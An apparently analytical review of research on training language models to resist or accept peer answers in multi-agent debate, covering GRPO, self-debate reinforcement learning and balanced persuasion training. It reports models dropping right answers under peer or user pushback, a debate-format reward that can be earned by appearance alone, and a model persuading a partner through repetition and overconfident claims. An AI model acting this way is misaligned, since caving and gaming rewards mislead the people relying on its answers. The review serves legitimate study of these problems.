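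The researchers report resistance and utility separately for this model against plausible wrong answers. GRPO raised resistance from 54.0% to 57.7% and utility from 13.9% to 16.7%. The starting resistance matches the untrained model's at 100% trust, so the comparison probably covers only that part of the test. Dividing 3,000 questions among three behaviors and five levels of trust leaves about 200 for each combination, and the untrained model would have started out right on about 130 of them. The margin of error on the change in resistance is then roughly 12 points, so a rise of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance.

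The rise in utility also doesn't show that the model learned to accept good answers from peers. Under plausible opposition, the peers don't offer the right answer unless a question has only two options, so the model must have found most of those corrections by itself. They still count as helpful flips by the usual measure.

### How much of the gain is just reasoning?

The model is instructed to give its answer "without any other information" in the test prompt, but to reason first in the GRPO training prompts. The untrained models therefore probably answered many questions without working them out. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored only 31% alone. A prompt encouraging confidence and critical thinking raised this to 67% without any training. After GRPO with peers, it scored 71%. Much of the apparent gain from training may be an existing ability that the plain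 test prompt did not bring out.

Reasoning can change conformity without any training about peers. Soffer and colleagues found that it halved the rate at which models adopted a wrong answer. Hussain and Nielbo had models reason before answering questions in exam subjects where they could usually derive the answer. The models' resistance to wrong answers rose by 7.2 points, and they accepted right answers from unanimous peers 9.6 points more often. On graduate-level science and short factual questions, reasoning improved one of these measures but worsened the other. Qu and colleagues likewise found that asking models to reason did not reliably reduce harmful answer changes while preserving helpful ones.

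Comparing a GRPO-trained model with an untrained one mixes the effects of learning to reason and learning to answer among peers. Comparing GRPO with and without peers is fairer, because both runs taught the models to reason. Compared with GRPO without peers, GRPO with peers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when the models answered alone and raised it by 4.0 points when peers were present. Accuracy with peers present rose in all five models, though only by about one point for each Llama model.

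Greater confidence probably doesn't explain why the GRPO models resist conformity. By the researchers' measure, models' average confidence in the right answers they kept fell from 0.88 before training to 0.72 after GRPO.

### Rewarding the form of a debate

In the debate-style runs, the model had to write an internal conversation between labeled voices, such as a "curious" and a "skeptical" one, before answering. Its reward was a weighted sum:

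reward = weight₁ × correctness + weight₂ × format + weight₃ × inner voices

A program scored the last part of the reward. It searched for the voice labels, grouped the turns by similarity of meaning to estimate the number of distinct voices, and gave credit when an earlier voice returned after another had spoken. A model could earn this part by writing two different-sounding voices, even if neither checked anything.

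With players in the prompt, debate-style training left almost the same gap between accuracy alone and in company as the plain correctness reward, but both accuracies were about four points lower. These runs changed the prompt and the reward together, so the averages don't show which one lowered accuracy. Song and colleagues also tried the debate prompt with a plain correctness reward and reported a relative accuracy change about one point better than the untrained models'. This small difference gives little reason to reward the appearance of an argument.

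### Training only on a model's mistakes

A developer might expect a model to learn most from questions it finds difficult. Song and colleagues tried two versions of this idea, keeping only questions on which the model's confidence was below the median, or only those it had originally answered wrong. Both versions made the effect of peers worse. These are averages for the three Qwen models with the plain correctness reward:

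| Training questions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.8% | 53.2% | −3.6 |
| All questions | 69.5% | 65.0% | −4.5 |
| Low-confidence questions | 68.7% | 56.5% | −12.2 |
| Originally wrong questions | 68.2% | 50.8% | −17.5 |

Training only on questions the models had originally answered wrong made them 11 points more accurate when they answered alone, but with peers they scored lower than before training. Testing them only without peers would have shown almost no difference between this training and training on all the questions.

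The incentives explain this well. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time alone, the players on a question act alike, and they disagree with the model. On the full training set, the model's original answer is right in 55% of these cases, while the players are right in half of the remaining 45%, or about 22%. The model therefore earns more reward by keeping its original answer than by adopting theirs.

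On questions the model originally got wrong, opposing players are right half the time, so the same reward trains it to drop its first answer and often to follow the players. In the test, this habit leads it to replace correct first answers with wrong ones. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't train the model to resist unless the training questions include enough cases where resisting is correct.

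### Did GRPO make the models more robust?

Song and colleagues give conflicting answers to this question in their 2025 paper. In the abstract, they write that the best GRPO setup "decreases the robustness to social influence compared to Base models", meaning the untrained ones. But in an appendix, they report an average relative accuracy change of −7.26% for GRPO and −7.70% for the untrained models, which would make GRPO slightly more robust.

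A mistake in the paper's summary table seems to account for this. The row for the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama matches that model's detailed results with the encouraging prompt in all four question categories. Using its ordinary-prompt results instead changes the untrained average to about −6.6%. GRPO then comes out slightly less robust, as the abstract states.

However, the difference is only 0.7 points, and GRPO with peers also raised solo accuracy by 7 to 11 points, depending on the setup. Higher solo accuracy worsens the relative change even if conformity stays the same, so such a small decline is weak evidence of more conformity.

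The mistake also changes the apparent effect of model size. The researchers reported that training with peers worsened the relative change by about four points in the two smallest models and improved it by about four in the larger ones. With the right row, the 8-billion-parameter Llama worsens from about −7% to −10% under the plain correctness reward, instead of improving from −13% as it seems to with the wrong row.

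The paper later appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). In this version, Song, Pala and colleagues wrote that carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and performance in smaller models, a group that now included all five of the models they had trained. They also renamed trust "rapport" and put more emphasis on size, adding models with more than 32 billion parameters. Encouraging prompts helped those larger models keep their accuracy with peers but made smaller ones more fragile.

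The training result doesn't seem to have changed. The conference version gives the same averages for the best setup, 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, a relative drop of 7.5%. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters, a wider set than the five trained ones, averaged a relative drop of 5.65%. The claim of better robustness holds in comparison with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO without peers. It also holds in comparison with untrained models if robustness just means accuracy with peers, but these averages don't support it on the relative measure. The description in the research group's code repository, declare-lab's *KAIROS*, still uses the 2025 abstract.

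### When one peer is always right

The KAIROS players are right too rarely for copying them to be a good strategy. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the KAIROS researchers, describes an experiment with peers that are right more often. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models with GRPO and a correctness reward. Each model had two scripted peers, one always right and one always wrong, and could see how both had answered five earlier questions. In some runs the models saw only the peers' current answers, and in others they also saw the peers' reasoning.

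They then tested the trained models with two wrong peers:

| Model and task | What peers provided | One peer right | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | Answers | 73.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, mathematics | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | Answers | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama, mathematics | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, code | Answers | 75.7% | 12.2% |
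| Qwen, code | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 32.4% |

Qwen scored 64.9% on the mathematics problems when it trained and answered without peers, so the model trained with peers' answers could probably have solved far more than 5.4% of them. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 74 questions, which would mean margins of error of up to 11 points, but the drops are much larger. Because the comparison doesn't include untrained models facing two wrong peers, it shows that a correctness reward can leave severe conformity in place, but not that the reward caused it.

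During training, the right answer was always in the prompt, so a model could earn the reward by choosing between two answers rather than solving the problem. To test how the models chose, Zhou and colleagues also had the previously reliable peer give the wrong answer and the unreliable peer give the right one. Qwen's mathematics score when it saw the peers' reasoning fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it was evidently judging the solutions and giving little weight to the peers' records. That is useful when one of the solutions is sound, but when neither is, the model needs to rely on its own work.

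This experiment extends the KAIROS results but does not replicate them, because it uses different peers, tasks and measures. No independent team appears to have repeated the KAIROS training runs, although the training code and configurations are public.

### What scripted peers cannot show

KAIROS loses part of the advantage of scripted peers because the program rebuilds the quiz around each model's original answers. A trained model and its untrained predecessor may therefore see different peer answers to the same question, and the plausible wrong answer is the one each version is most likely to choose.

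Real peers make more mistakes on hard questions, but the KAIROS players are about as likely to be wrong on an easy question as on a hard one. A model trained with them therefore has little chance to learn that agreement among peers is stronger evidence on some questions than on others. It also can't learn to weigh arguments, because the players give answers without reasons.

The players also answer only once, whatever the model writes, so the model can't persuade anyone by keeping a right answer or mislead the next agent by giving in. Such an experiment can measure whether training makes one model harder for peers to sway, but not whether a group of these models would correct errors or spread them.

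## Can a model learn to weigh rival answers by debating itself?

A model can learn to weigh arguments only if its training includes some, and the KAIROS runs included none. One way to supply them is to have the model compare its own rival solutions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models this way and found that they then gained more from debate. The paper builds on a mathematical result that may explain why models without such training gain so little.

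### Why debate may leave the average belief unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven tests, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B, one copy averaged 72.1%, a majority vote without discussion scored 76.9%, and the best of nine versions of debate scored 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%, respectively.

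Du and colleagues had found debate slightly better than voting. Their disagreement with Choi and colleagues may come partly from how a program reads the final answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du's method to extract Qwen's answers to school word problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they had every agent write its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%.

To explain why voting did so well, they modeled an agent's belief as a tally of points. Suppose an agent has 10 points, five for the right answer and five for wrong ones, so it gives the right answer half the time. After each round, it adds one point to an answer for each agent that gave it, including itself. Five agents with the same tally give 2.5 right answers on average, so the right answer's expected tally rises to 7.5 points out of 15, which is still 50%.

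If four of the five agents happen to be right in a single debate, the belief rises to 9/15, or 60%, and if only one is right, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. Over many debates, these changes average out to zero. A process like this is called a martingale, which means its expected next value always equals its current value.

The result depends on strong assumptions. All the agents start with the same tally and read all the answers. Every answer counts equally, however good its reasoning, and no agent checks a solution or notices its own mistake. The proof also covers other groups in which each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition can fail when agents read only their neighbors in a line or ring, because some then see more right answers than others.

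Agents can conform a great deal without any change in accuracy. The imaginary agents respond only to how many agents give each answer, yet their expected accuracy never changes, because harmful and helpful flips are equally common. If they start out right 60% of the time and give up a quarter of their right answers, that alone lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points. They must also correct 37.5% of their wrong answers to make up the loss.

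Real models fit this picture only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the copies' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round. For Qwen, it stayed at 79% on a sentence-completion test but fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds on formal logic. The reported averages begin at round 1. If that means after the first exchange, they leave out the largest change, because a single Qwen scored 81% on arithmetic in the main results and the copies averaged 54% at round 1. So harmful flips probably outnumber helpful ones on some tasks.

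Choi and colleagues also estimated what debate could achieve without harmful flips. They used the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was right, while agents with wrong answers went on debating. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate. The 83% overstates the benefit of resistance, because agents get several guesses and the program locks in lucky ones too. In a version without the answer key, they had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. That raised the score to 75%, still below the 77% from voting before the debate.

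### What a critique adds

Agents in a real debate can also check each other's reasoning. Liu and colleagues add this to the tally model as a "private critique". After reading the other solutions, an agent gives out a fixed number of extra points according to its own judgment of which answer is right. The expected belief then changes as follows:

expected next belief = current belief + δ / (‖α‖ + C)

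Here ‖α‖ is the number of points already in the tally, and C is the number added this round by the critique and the peers' answers together. The critique advantage, δ, is the average number of points the critique gives to the right answer, minus the number it would give if it repeated the agent's current belief.

For the agent with 10 points and a belief of 50%, five answers add one point each and the critique adds five, so C is 10. If the critique puts 70% of its points on the right answer, it gives that answer 3.5 points instead of 2.5, so δ is 1 and the belief rises by 1/20, or 0.05. Counting the points directly gives the same result. The right answer starts with 5 points and gains an expected 2.5 from the answers and 3.5 from the critique, for a total of 11 out of 20, or 55%.

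The gains shrink quickly. In the next round the tally holds 20 points, and a critique of the same quality has an advantage of only 0.75 because the belief is now 55%. The belief rises by 0.75/30, or 0.025. If long or confident wrong solutions lead the agent to put only 40% of its critique's points on the right answer when its belief is 50%, δ is −0.5 and the belief falls.

The model separates persuasion from conformity. The critique responds to reasons, while the points for peers' answers depend only on how many peers chose each one. Liu and colleagues let the weight of those points vary, but under their assumptions it affects average accuracy only by changing C. Training could therefore raise accuracy by improving the critique while leaving the agent just as ready to conform. The theorem also shows only what would follow if training improved the critique, not that training does improve it.

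Debate may also depart from the neutral result if agents take each other's confidence into account. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. In their version of the tally model, beliefs drift toward the right answer if confident answers count for more and are more often correct. They also tried starting debates with more varied answers. This makes it more likely that some agent starts with the right answer, but later updates still don't favor it on average. Their proof assumes that more variety never lowers the chance of success, which may be false when most of the original answers were already right. Debate with both changes beat ordinary debate and majority voting across six tests.

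### How similarity wastes votes

A vote works best when voters make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

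N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent voters, and a hundred agents are equivalent to only about two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same factor from how much the share of correct votes varies between questions. The equivalent number of voters roughly indicates how much information a vote contains, but doesn't predict the vote's exact accuracy.

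Different models can make strongly correlated errors even before they discuss anything. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. Each was right about 82% of the time, and their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% if their errors had been independent.

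Discussion can increase the correlation, because all the agents read the same text. Discussion can also make a vote less accurate while improving every agent's accuracy. Suppose debate raises the accuracy of the five agents above from 60% to 65% but leaves them unanimous on every question. The accuracy of their vote then falls from 68% to 65%.

### How self-debate training works

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, trains a single model with correctness rewards. It uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO and about 17,000 mathematics problems:

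1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program scores each one +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program discards problems on which all eight get the same score.
2. The program picks two of the solutions. It either draws them at random or takes one with the most common final answer and one with the second most common.
3. It presents one solution as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt tells the model to find where they conflict, check the disputed steps, and switch if the other agent is right or defend its answer otherwise.
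4. The model writes four or eight new solutions, depending on its size, and the program scores them in the same way.
5. The algorithm updates the model on both the original solutions and the new ones.

Both stages reward each solution only for its own correctness, so the first solutions earn nothing for helping the second. When the program chooses solutions by how common their answers are, it also shuffles their order. The more common answer is usually more likely to be right, so the model might otherwise learn to pick whichever came first. After shuffling, either solution is equally likely to appear as the model's own, so always keeping that answer and always switching earn the same average reward. To do better, the model has to judge the solutions or solve the problem again. The KAIROS runs that used only originally wrong answers lacked this balance, because keeping the first answer was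 always wrong.

However, the model practices with one peer at a time, so it never has to resist several peers who agree. Sometimes both solutions in a pair are wrong, which gives the model some practice at rejecting both. This may help it avoid the weakness that Zhou and colleagues found in models that had always trained with one reliable peer, but Liu and colleagues don't report a test in which every peer is wrong.

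### What the training achieved

The researchers trained three open Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared self-debate with ordinary DAPO training on the same set of problems. In the tests, five copies of a model answered alone and then again after reading one another's solutions. The table averages four mathematics tests, with five runs of each:

| Model | Training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Change in points |
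|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alone | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| | Self-debate, random pairs | 33.6% | 35.8% | +2.2 |
| | Self-debate, most frequent pairs | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Alone | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| | Self-debate, random pairs | 53.7% | 55.6% | +1.9 |
| | Self-debate, most frequent pairs | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Alone | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
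| | Self-debate, random pairs | 56.4% | 60.0% | +3.6 |
| | Self-debate, most frequent pairs | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

For the largest model, frequency-based self-debate raised the score after debate by 8.0 points. Better initial answers account for 2.5 points, and the other 5.5 come from the debate itself.

In each average, 100 problems make up three-quarters of the score, because the four tests count equally and three of them are competition papers with 40, 30 and 30 problems. The fourth test, MATH500, has 500 problems, and the gains from debate were smaller there. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points by debating when it had trained alone, and still lost 1.1 after training with frequency-based self-debate. The largest model went from losing 1.3 points to gaining 0.2.

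Self-debate also takes more computation than ordinary training, since the model writes and learns from extra solutions. To check whether this explained the improvement, Liu and colleagues stopped training the 4-billion-parameter model after 125 steps instead of 200, so that it used less total computation than the ordinary run. It still gained 4.0 points from debate and scored 55.8% afterward, compared with 52.9% for the model trained alone. Prompting didn't remove the self-debate model's advantage either. With a prompt that told agents to reflect, the model trained alone lost 2.6 points by debating, while the self-debate model gained 1.5.

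The benefit of self-debate training carried over to groups that mixed models of different sizes. A group of three 4-billion-parameter and two 3-billion-parameter agents gained 5.0 points from debate if all had trained by self-debate, and 2.5 if all had trained alone. The benefit was much weaker outside mathematics. On four tests of common sense, medicine and human preferences, debate lowered the average score by 1.2 points after ordinary training and raised it by 0.2 or 0.5 after self-debate training, depending on how the program chose the pairs. Debate also made news summaries less similar to the reference versions, whichever way the agents had trained.

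### Did harmful flips become rarer?

Liu and colleagues counted harmful and helpful flips for the 4-billion-parameter model after one round of debate. Their counts allow a rough estimate of resistance and utility, using the model's accuracy from a separate test without peers. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for frequency-based self-debate:

| Test | Harmful flips, share of all answers | Helpful flips, share of all answers | Estimated resistance | Estimated utility |
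|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 7.5% → 4.9% | 5.8% → 6.1% | 91% → 94% | 34% → 34% |
| AMC 2023 | 3.5% → 1.5% | 8.5% → 14.5% | 95% → 98% | 30% → 56% |
| AIME 2024 | 1.3% → 0.7% | 4.7% → 10.7% | 95% → 97% | 6% → 15% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.7% → 1.5% | 2.0% → 6.2% | 97% → 94% | 3% → 8% |

On three of the four tests, the model kept more of its right answers and corrected at least as many wrong ones, so it hadn't simply become more or less likely to change its answers. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it switched from right answers to wrong ones more often.

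The evidence for fewer harmful flips comes almost entirely from MATH500. The percentages for the two smaller tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, convert to whole numbers of flips if they come from a single run of five agents. On that assumption, harmful flips fell from seven to three on AMC 2023 and from two to one on AIME 2024, which could easily be chance. On MATH500 they fell from about 190 to 120. The rise in helpful flips, by contrast, appears mainly on the small tests. The increase from 17 to 29 on AMC 2023 could come from a handful of problems on which several agents changed their answers together.

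Some evidence suggests that training can improve both rates at once. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a study of how models respond to pushback, finds that when a model can't finish its reasoning, caving in and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change answers. When the model has room to reason, they behave like separate tendencies, and self-correction has the larger effect. Liu and colleagues' models trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, or word pieces, per response, which is enough for long solutions.

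But the flip counts don't measure how much the model conforms, because Liu and colleagues didn't control for spontaneous revision. Self-debate gives a model thousands of chances to practice second attempts, so it may have become better at finding its own mistakes. The peers had also changed, and because they always gave reasons, some flips may reflect persuasion rather than conformity.

The researchers also had a language model grade how well each version identified disagreements, criticized the rival solutions and decided whether to revise its own. The average total rose from 3.17 to 3.74 out of 9, mostly because of more specific criticism and better engagement with peers. The grade for whether the criticism was correct rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. On AIME 2024, this grade barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.47, although helpful flips more than doubled. Some of the new corrections may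 therefore come from solving the problem again rather than from finding the flaw in a rival solution.

### Why longer debates still go wrong

On the three competition papers, accuracy rose in the early rounds and later declined, both with and without self-debate training. The trained models were more accurate in every round. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to shrinking gains from critique and growing similarity between agents. The pattern fits their theory, but they don't report how the correlation between agents changed from round to round, and critiques that became misleading could also cause a decline.

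An example from MATH500 shows how debate might spread a wrong answer. The task was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One agent found this expression but then gave the coefficient of k, 2, as its final answer. Over the next two rounds, other agents also looked for the coefficient in long solutions, and more of them ended on the wrong answer. Before debate, wrong responses averaged 7,121 tokens and correct ones 2,227. The researchers suspect that long wrong solutions dominate the text the agents share. However, hard problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more errors, so these averages don't show that length itself makes a solution more persuasive. An experiment could test this by having scripted peers present long and short versions of the same wrong argument.

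Other work also finds that models can abandon right answers late in a debate. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) examines debates between copies of one model in which an initially right majority broke down. The breakdown first appeared in round 2 in 18.6% of these cases and in round 3 in 22.5%. Agreement is not a safe signal to stop, either. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by round 3 they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 (24%) of them. Rewarding consensus would reinforce these wrong answers as well as correct ones.

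### Self-play in games

Self-play can also use games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, rewarding each side according to the result. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning tests without training on mathematics problems. The researchers measured reasoning and success in games, but not whether the model yielded to peers.

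In the closest available test, *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a SPIRAL-trained version of Qwen3-4B in a competitive debate system. It averaged 73.4% there, compared with 72.5% for the original model. The gain was larger when the model answered alone, from 60.7% to 63.8%. These scores don't separate harmful flips from helpful ones, and nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how such games affect conformity. Opponents in poker or negotiation have reason to mislead, so a model trained on these games might learn to distrust others, including peers who are trying to help.

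## Can a model be trained to yield only to peers who are right?

A model that distrusts everyone keeps its wrong answers along with its right ones, and a model that defers to everyone gives up both. Which habit a model learns depends on the disagreements it meets in training. Suppose the peers on a question all give the same answer, and the model earns 1 point if its own final answer is right:

| | Peers are right | Peers are wrong |
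|---|---|---|
| **Model is right alone** | They agree, so there is nothing to decide | Keeping earns 1, switching earns 0 |
| **Model is wrong alone** | Keeping earns 0, switching earns 1 | Neither earns anything |

A model trained only with peers who are wrong should learn to always keep its answer, and one trained only with peers who are right should learn to always switch. Mixing the two cases helps only if the mix is fairly even. Suppose a model can tell who is right in 70% of the disagreements where one side is right. If its own answer is right in half of those disagreements, judging case by case gives an average reward of 0.7, while always keeping or always switching gives 0.5. If its own answer is right in 90% of them, always keeping it gives 0.9, so the reward favors that habit over judging case by case.

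In the KAIROS study, Song and colleagues found that models trained only on questions they had originally got wrong later dropped right answers too. *Free-MAD* (2025), which proposes a form of debate that discourages conformity, notes the opposite risk, that agents can become too stubborn on simple tasks and lose accuracy.

### Why a filter is not enough

Instead of training the model, a developer might try to block harmful changes of answer as they happen. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a change can be harmful only if the first answer was right. A filter that blocks harmful changes and allows helpful ones therefore has to determine whether the first answer was right.

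Hu tested how well a model's stated confidence, word probabilities and internal activity reveal whether its first answer is right. Given one right first answer and one wrong one, the best signal was higher for the right one 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter that blocked 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. Hu also altered the model's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence in its first answer. This changed how often it switched, but harmful and helpful changes rose and fell together.

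*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents under pressure from users. Prompts meant to protect the agents mainly changed how readily they conceded, whether the user was right or wrong.

In Hu's experiment, the models saw only a tally of their peers' votes and had no training for the task. Training might overcome this limit by improving a model's ability to judge when it is right, or by teaching it to use information that a tally leaves out, such as peers' arguments and track records.

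### Training on both kinds of persuasion

An early attempt came from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They used conversations between two small models to produce training examples of both kinds:

1. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each answer a trivia question separately.
2. They take turns replying. At each turn, the model writes several alternative replies under different instructions. A persuader appeals to logic, to emotion or to its own credibility, and a listener either accepts or resists.
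3. Each alternative starts its own branch of the conversation. A branch ends when the two models agree, or after four turns.
4. A program scores every reply. A reply earns 1 point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it.
5. The program compares alternative replies to the same message. If their answers differ, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response and the other the rejected one.

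Because later scores are added up, a reply that only expresses disagreement can still win if it leads the conversation toward the right answer. The formula as written can also favor needless argument. Accepting a right answer ends the branch with 1 point, but a listener that wrongly refuses it can get 2 if its partner then defends the answer in two alternative replies.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three versions of each model, first by imitating the preferred replies and then with DPO. One version saw only examples of resisting wrong answers, another only examples of accepting right ones, and the balanced version saw both in equal numbers. The test was balanced too. In half of its conversations a right answer met a wrong challenge, and in the other half a wrong answer met a right one. Each cell below gives the share of right answers kept, then the share of wrong answers corrected:

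| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Accept only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
| Resist only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Balanced | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

The trade-off is clearest in Mistral. Resist-only training raised the share of right answers the model kept by 39 points but lowered the share of errors it corrected by 43. Balanced training raised the first share by 28 points and lowered the second by only 6. Accept-only training changed the small models little, probably because they already yielded to peers so easily.

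Two other tests measured resistance only. In one, an adversary argued for a false answer over several turns. The untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama adopted the false answer 61% of the time, the resist-only version 15% and the balanced version 23%. Balanced training lowered Mistral's rate only from 44% to 42%. In the other test, the user only expressed doubt, asking "Are you sure?" The large Llama's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% without training and stayed at 73% after balanced training. Resist-only training also prevented the drop, but models trained that way averaged only 44% accuracy before any challenge, because some of them refused to answer questions.

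### Was the model judging arguments?

The balanced model may have learned to compare two answers and choose the one it rates as more plausible, rather than to weigh arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used six features of each exchange to predict whether the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama would switch answers, and were right in 96% of cases. They did almost as well with just two features, the probabilities that the model itself gave to its current answer and to the rival one. How confident each side sounded did not significantly improve the predictions.

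That approach is sensible for trivia, where a reply of one or two sentences can offer little evidence, but it fails when the wrong answer is a common misconception that the model shares.

The balanced test also can't show whether a model is judging when to yield or just recalling the answer. Its conversations came from the two small models, so the "earlier answer" that the large Llama had to keep or correct was not its own. A model that ignored the conversation and answered from memory would pass both halves of the test whenever it knew the answer. The large Llama could answer 73% of ordinary trivia questions alone, and after balanced training it scored 75% on this test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because questions on which two small models disagree are probably harder than average.

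### A strong model and a weak one

The researchers then had the large Llama discuss 1,000 trivia questions with the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. Before the large model was trained, the result depended on which model spoke first. Both gave their first answers independently, so the model that spoke first was also the first to respond to a rival answer, and the first to give way. When the large model spoke first, the pair lost 82% of the large model's lead over the small one. After balanced training of the large model, the pair lost 18%. Average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%.

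On a test of common-sense reasoning, the training helped only in the unfavorable order:

| Who spoke first | Large model untrained | Large model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| Large model | 73.2% | 78.5% |

The trained model didn't always persuade its partner with good reasons. In 11 of the 20 conversations the researchers read, it relied on some kind of repetition, and both models made claims such as being "100% confident." Part of the team's gain may therefore come from the small model conforming to a partner that was usually right.

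All three models date from 2024 or earlier and gave short answers. Later work kept the balanced approach but changed the training data. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) again compares resistance-only and balanced DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but takes two preference pairs from each persuasion turn. One pair favors a better conversational reply, and the other favors the correct stance after the turn. Liu and colleagues' self-debate training replaced short trivia claims with full mathematical solutions, which a model can check step by step.

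### Learning whom to trust

When a model can check neither the answer nor the argument, it can still ask whether a peer has been reliable before. Zhou and colleagues found that models with an ordinary correctness reward mostly ignored peers' records. Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task in two:

1. The model sees only the record of how each peer answered earlier questions. It writes a profile of the peers and, in the main version, names the most trustworthy one.
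2. The model then sees the profile, the new question and the peers' responses to it, and gives its own answer.

The model earns 1 point in the first stage for naming the reliable peer and a separate reward in the second stage for a correct answer. The record lists the peers' answers without marking which were right, so the model has to grade them itself.

Separating the stages turned out to be essential. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-3B when one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong:

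| Training | Math, answers only | Math, with reasoning | Code, answers only | Code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, correctness reward | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, both rewards | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, correctness reward | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, both rewards | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

In single-stage training, rewarding the model for naming the reliable peer made its answers worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model guessed who was reliable from the current responses instead of studying the record. Hiding the current question removes the shortcut. The perfect scores still reflect deference, but to a reliable peer, since a model that identified that peer and copied it would be right every time.

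A harder test used four peers, one who was always right and three who defended wrong answers. Training contributed little for Qwen3-4B, which scored 82.2% on MMLU-Pro with the two-stage method and 84.4% with the same prompts but no training. It scored 70.0% when it saw the peers' answers without their record, which the two-stage method includes. For Qwen3-8B, training raised the score from 70.0% to 83.3%. The test had only 90 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

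Identifying a reliable peer from its record also requires some knowledge of the subject. On MMLU-Pro, the models identified the reliable peer 82% to 100% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, the larger models did so at least 85% of the time, but the two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### When the trusted peer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues repeated their role swap with this method, making the trusted peer wrong and another peer right. The table shows MMLU-Pro results for the version with a free-form profile. Only Qwen3-4B had special training; the other models followed the two-stage prompts.

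| Model | Alone | Trusted peer right | Trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

The researchers take these drops as proof that the models use the profiles. Compared with working alone, Gemini scores 11 points higher when the trusted peer is right and 39 points lower when that peer is wrong. By these figures, listening helps Gemini only if the trusted peer is right more than 78% of the time. GPT-5-mini gains less when the peer is right but loses nothing when the peer is wrong, which suggests that it keeps checking the answers itself.

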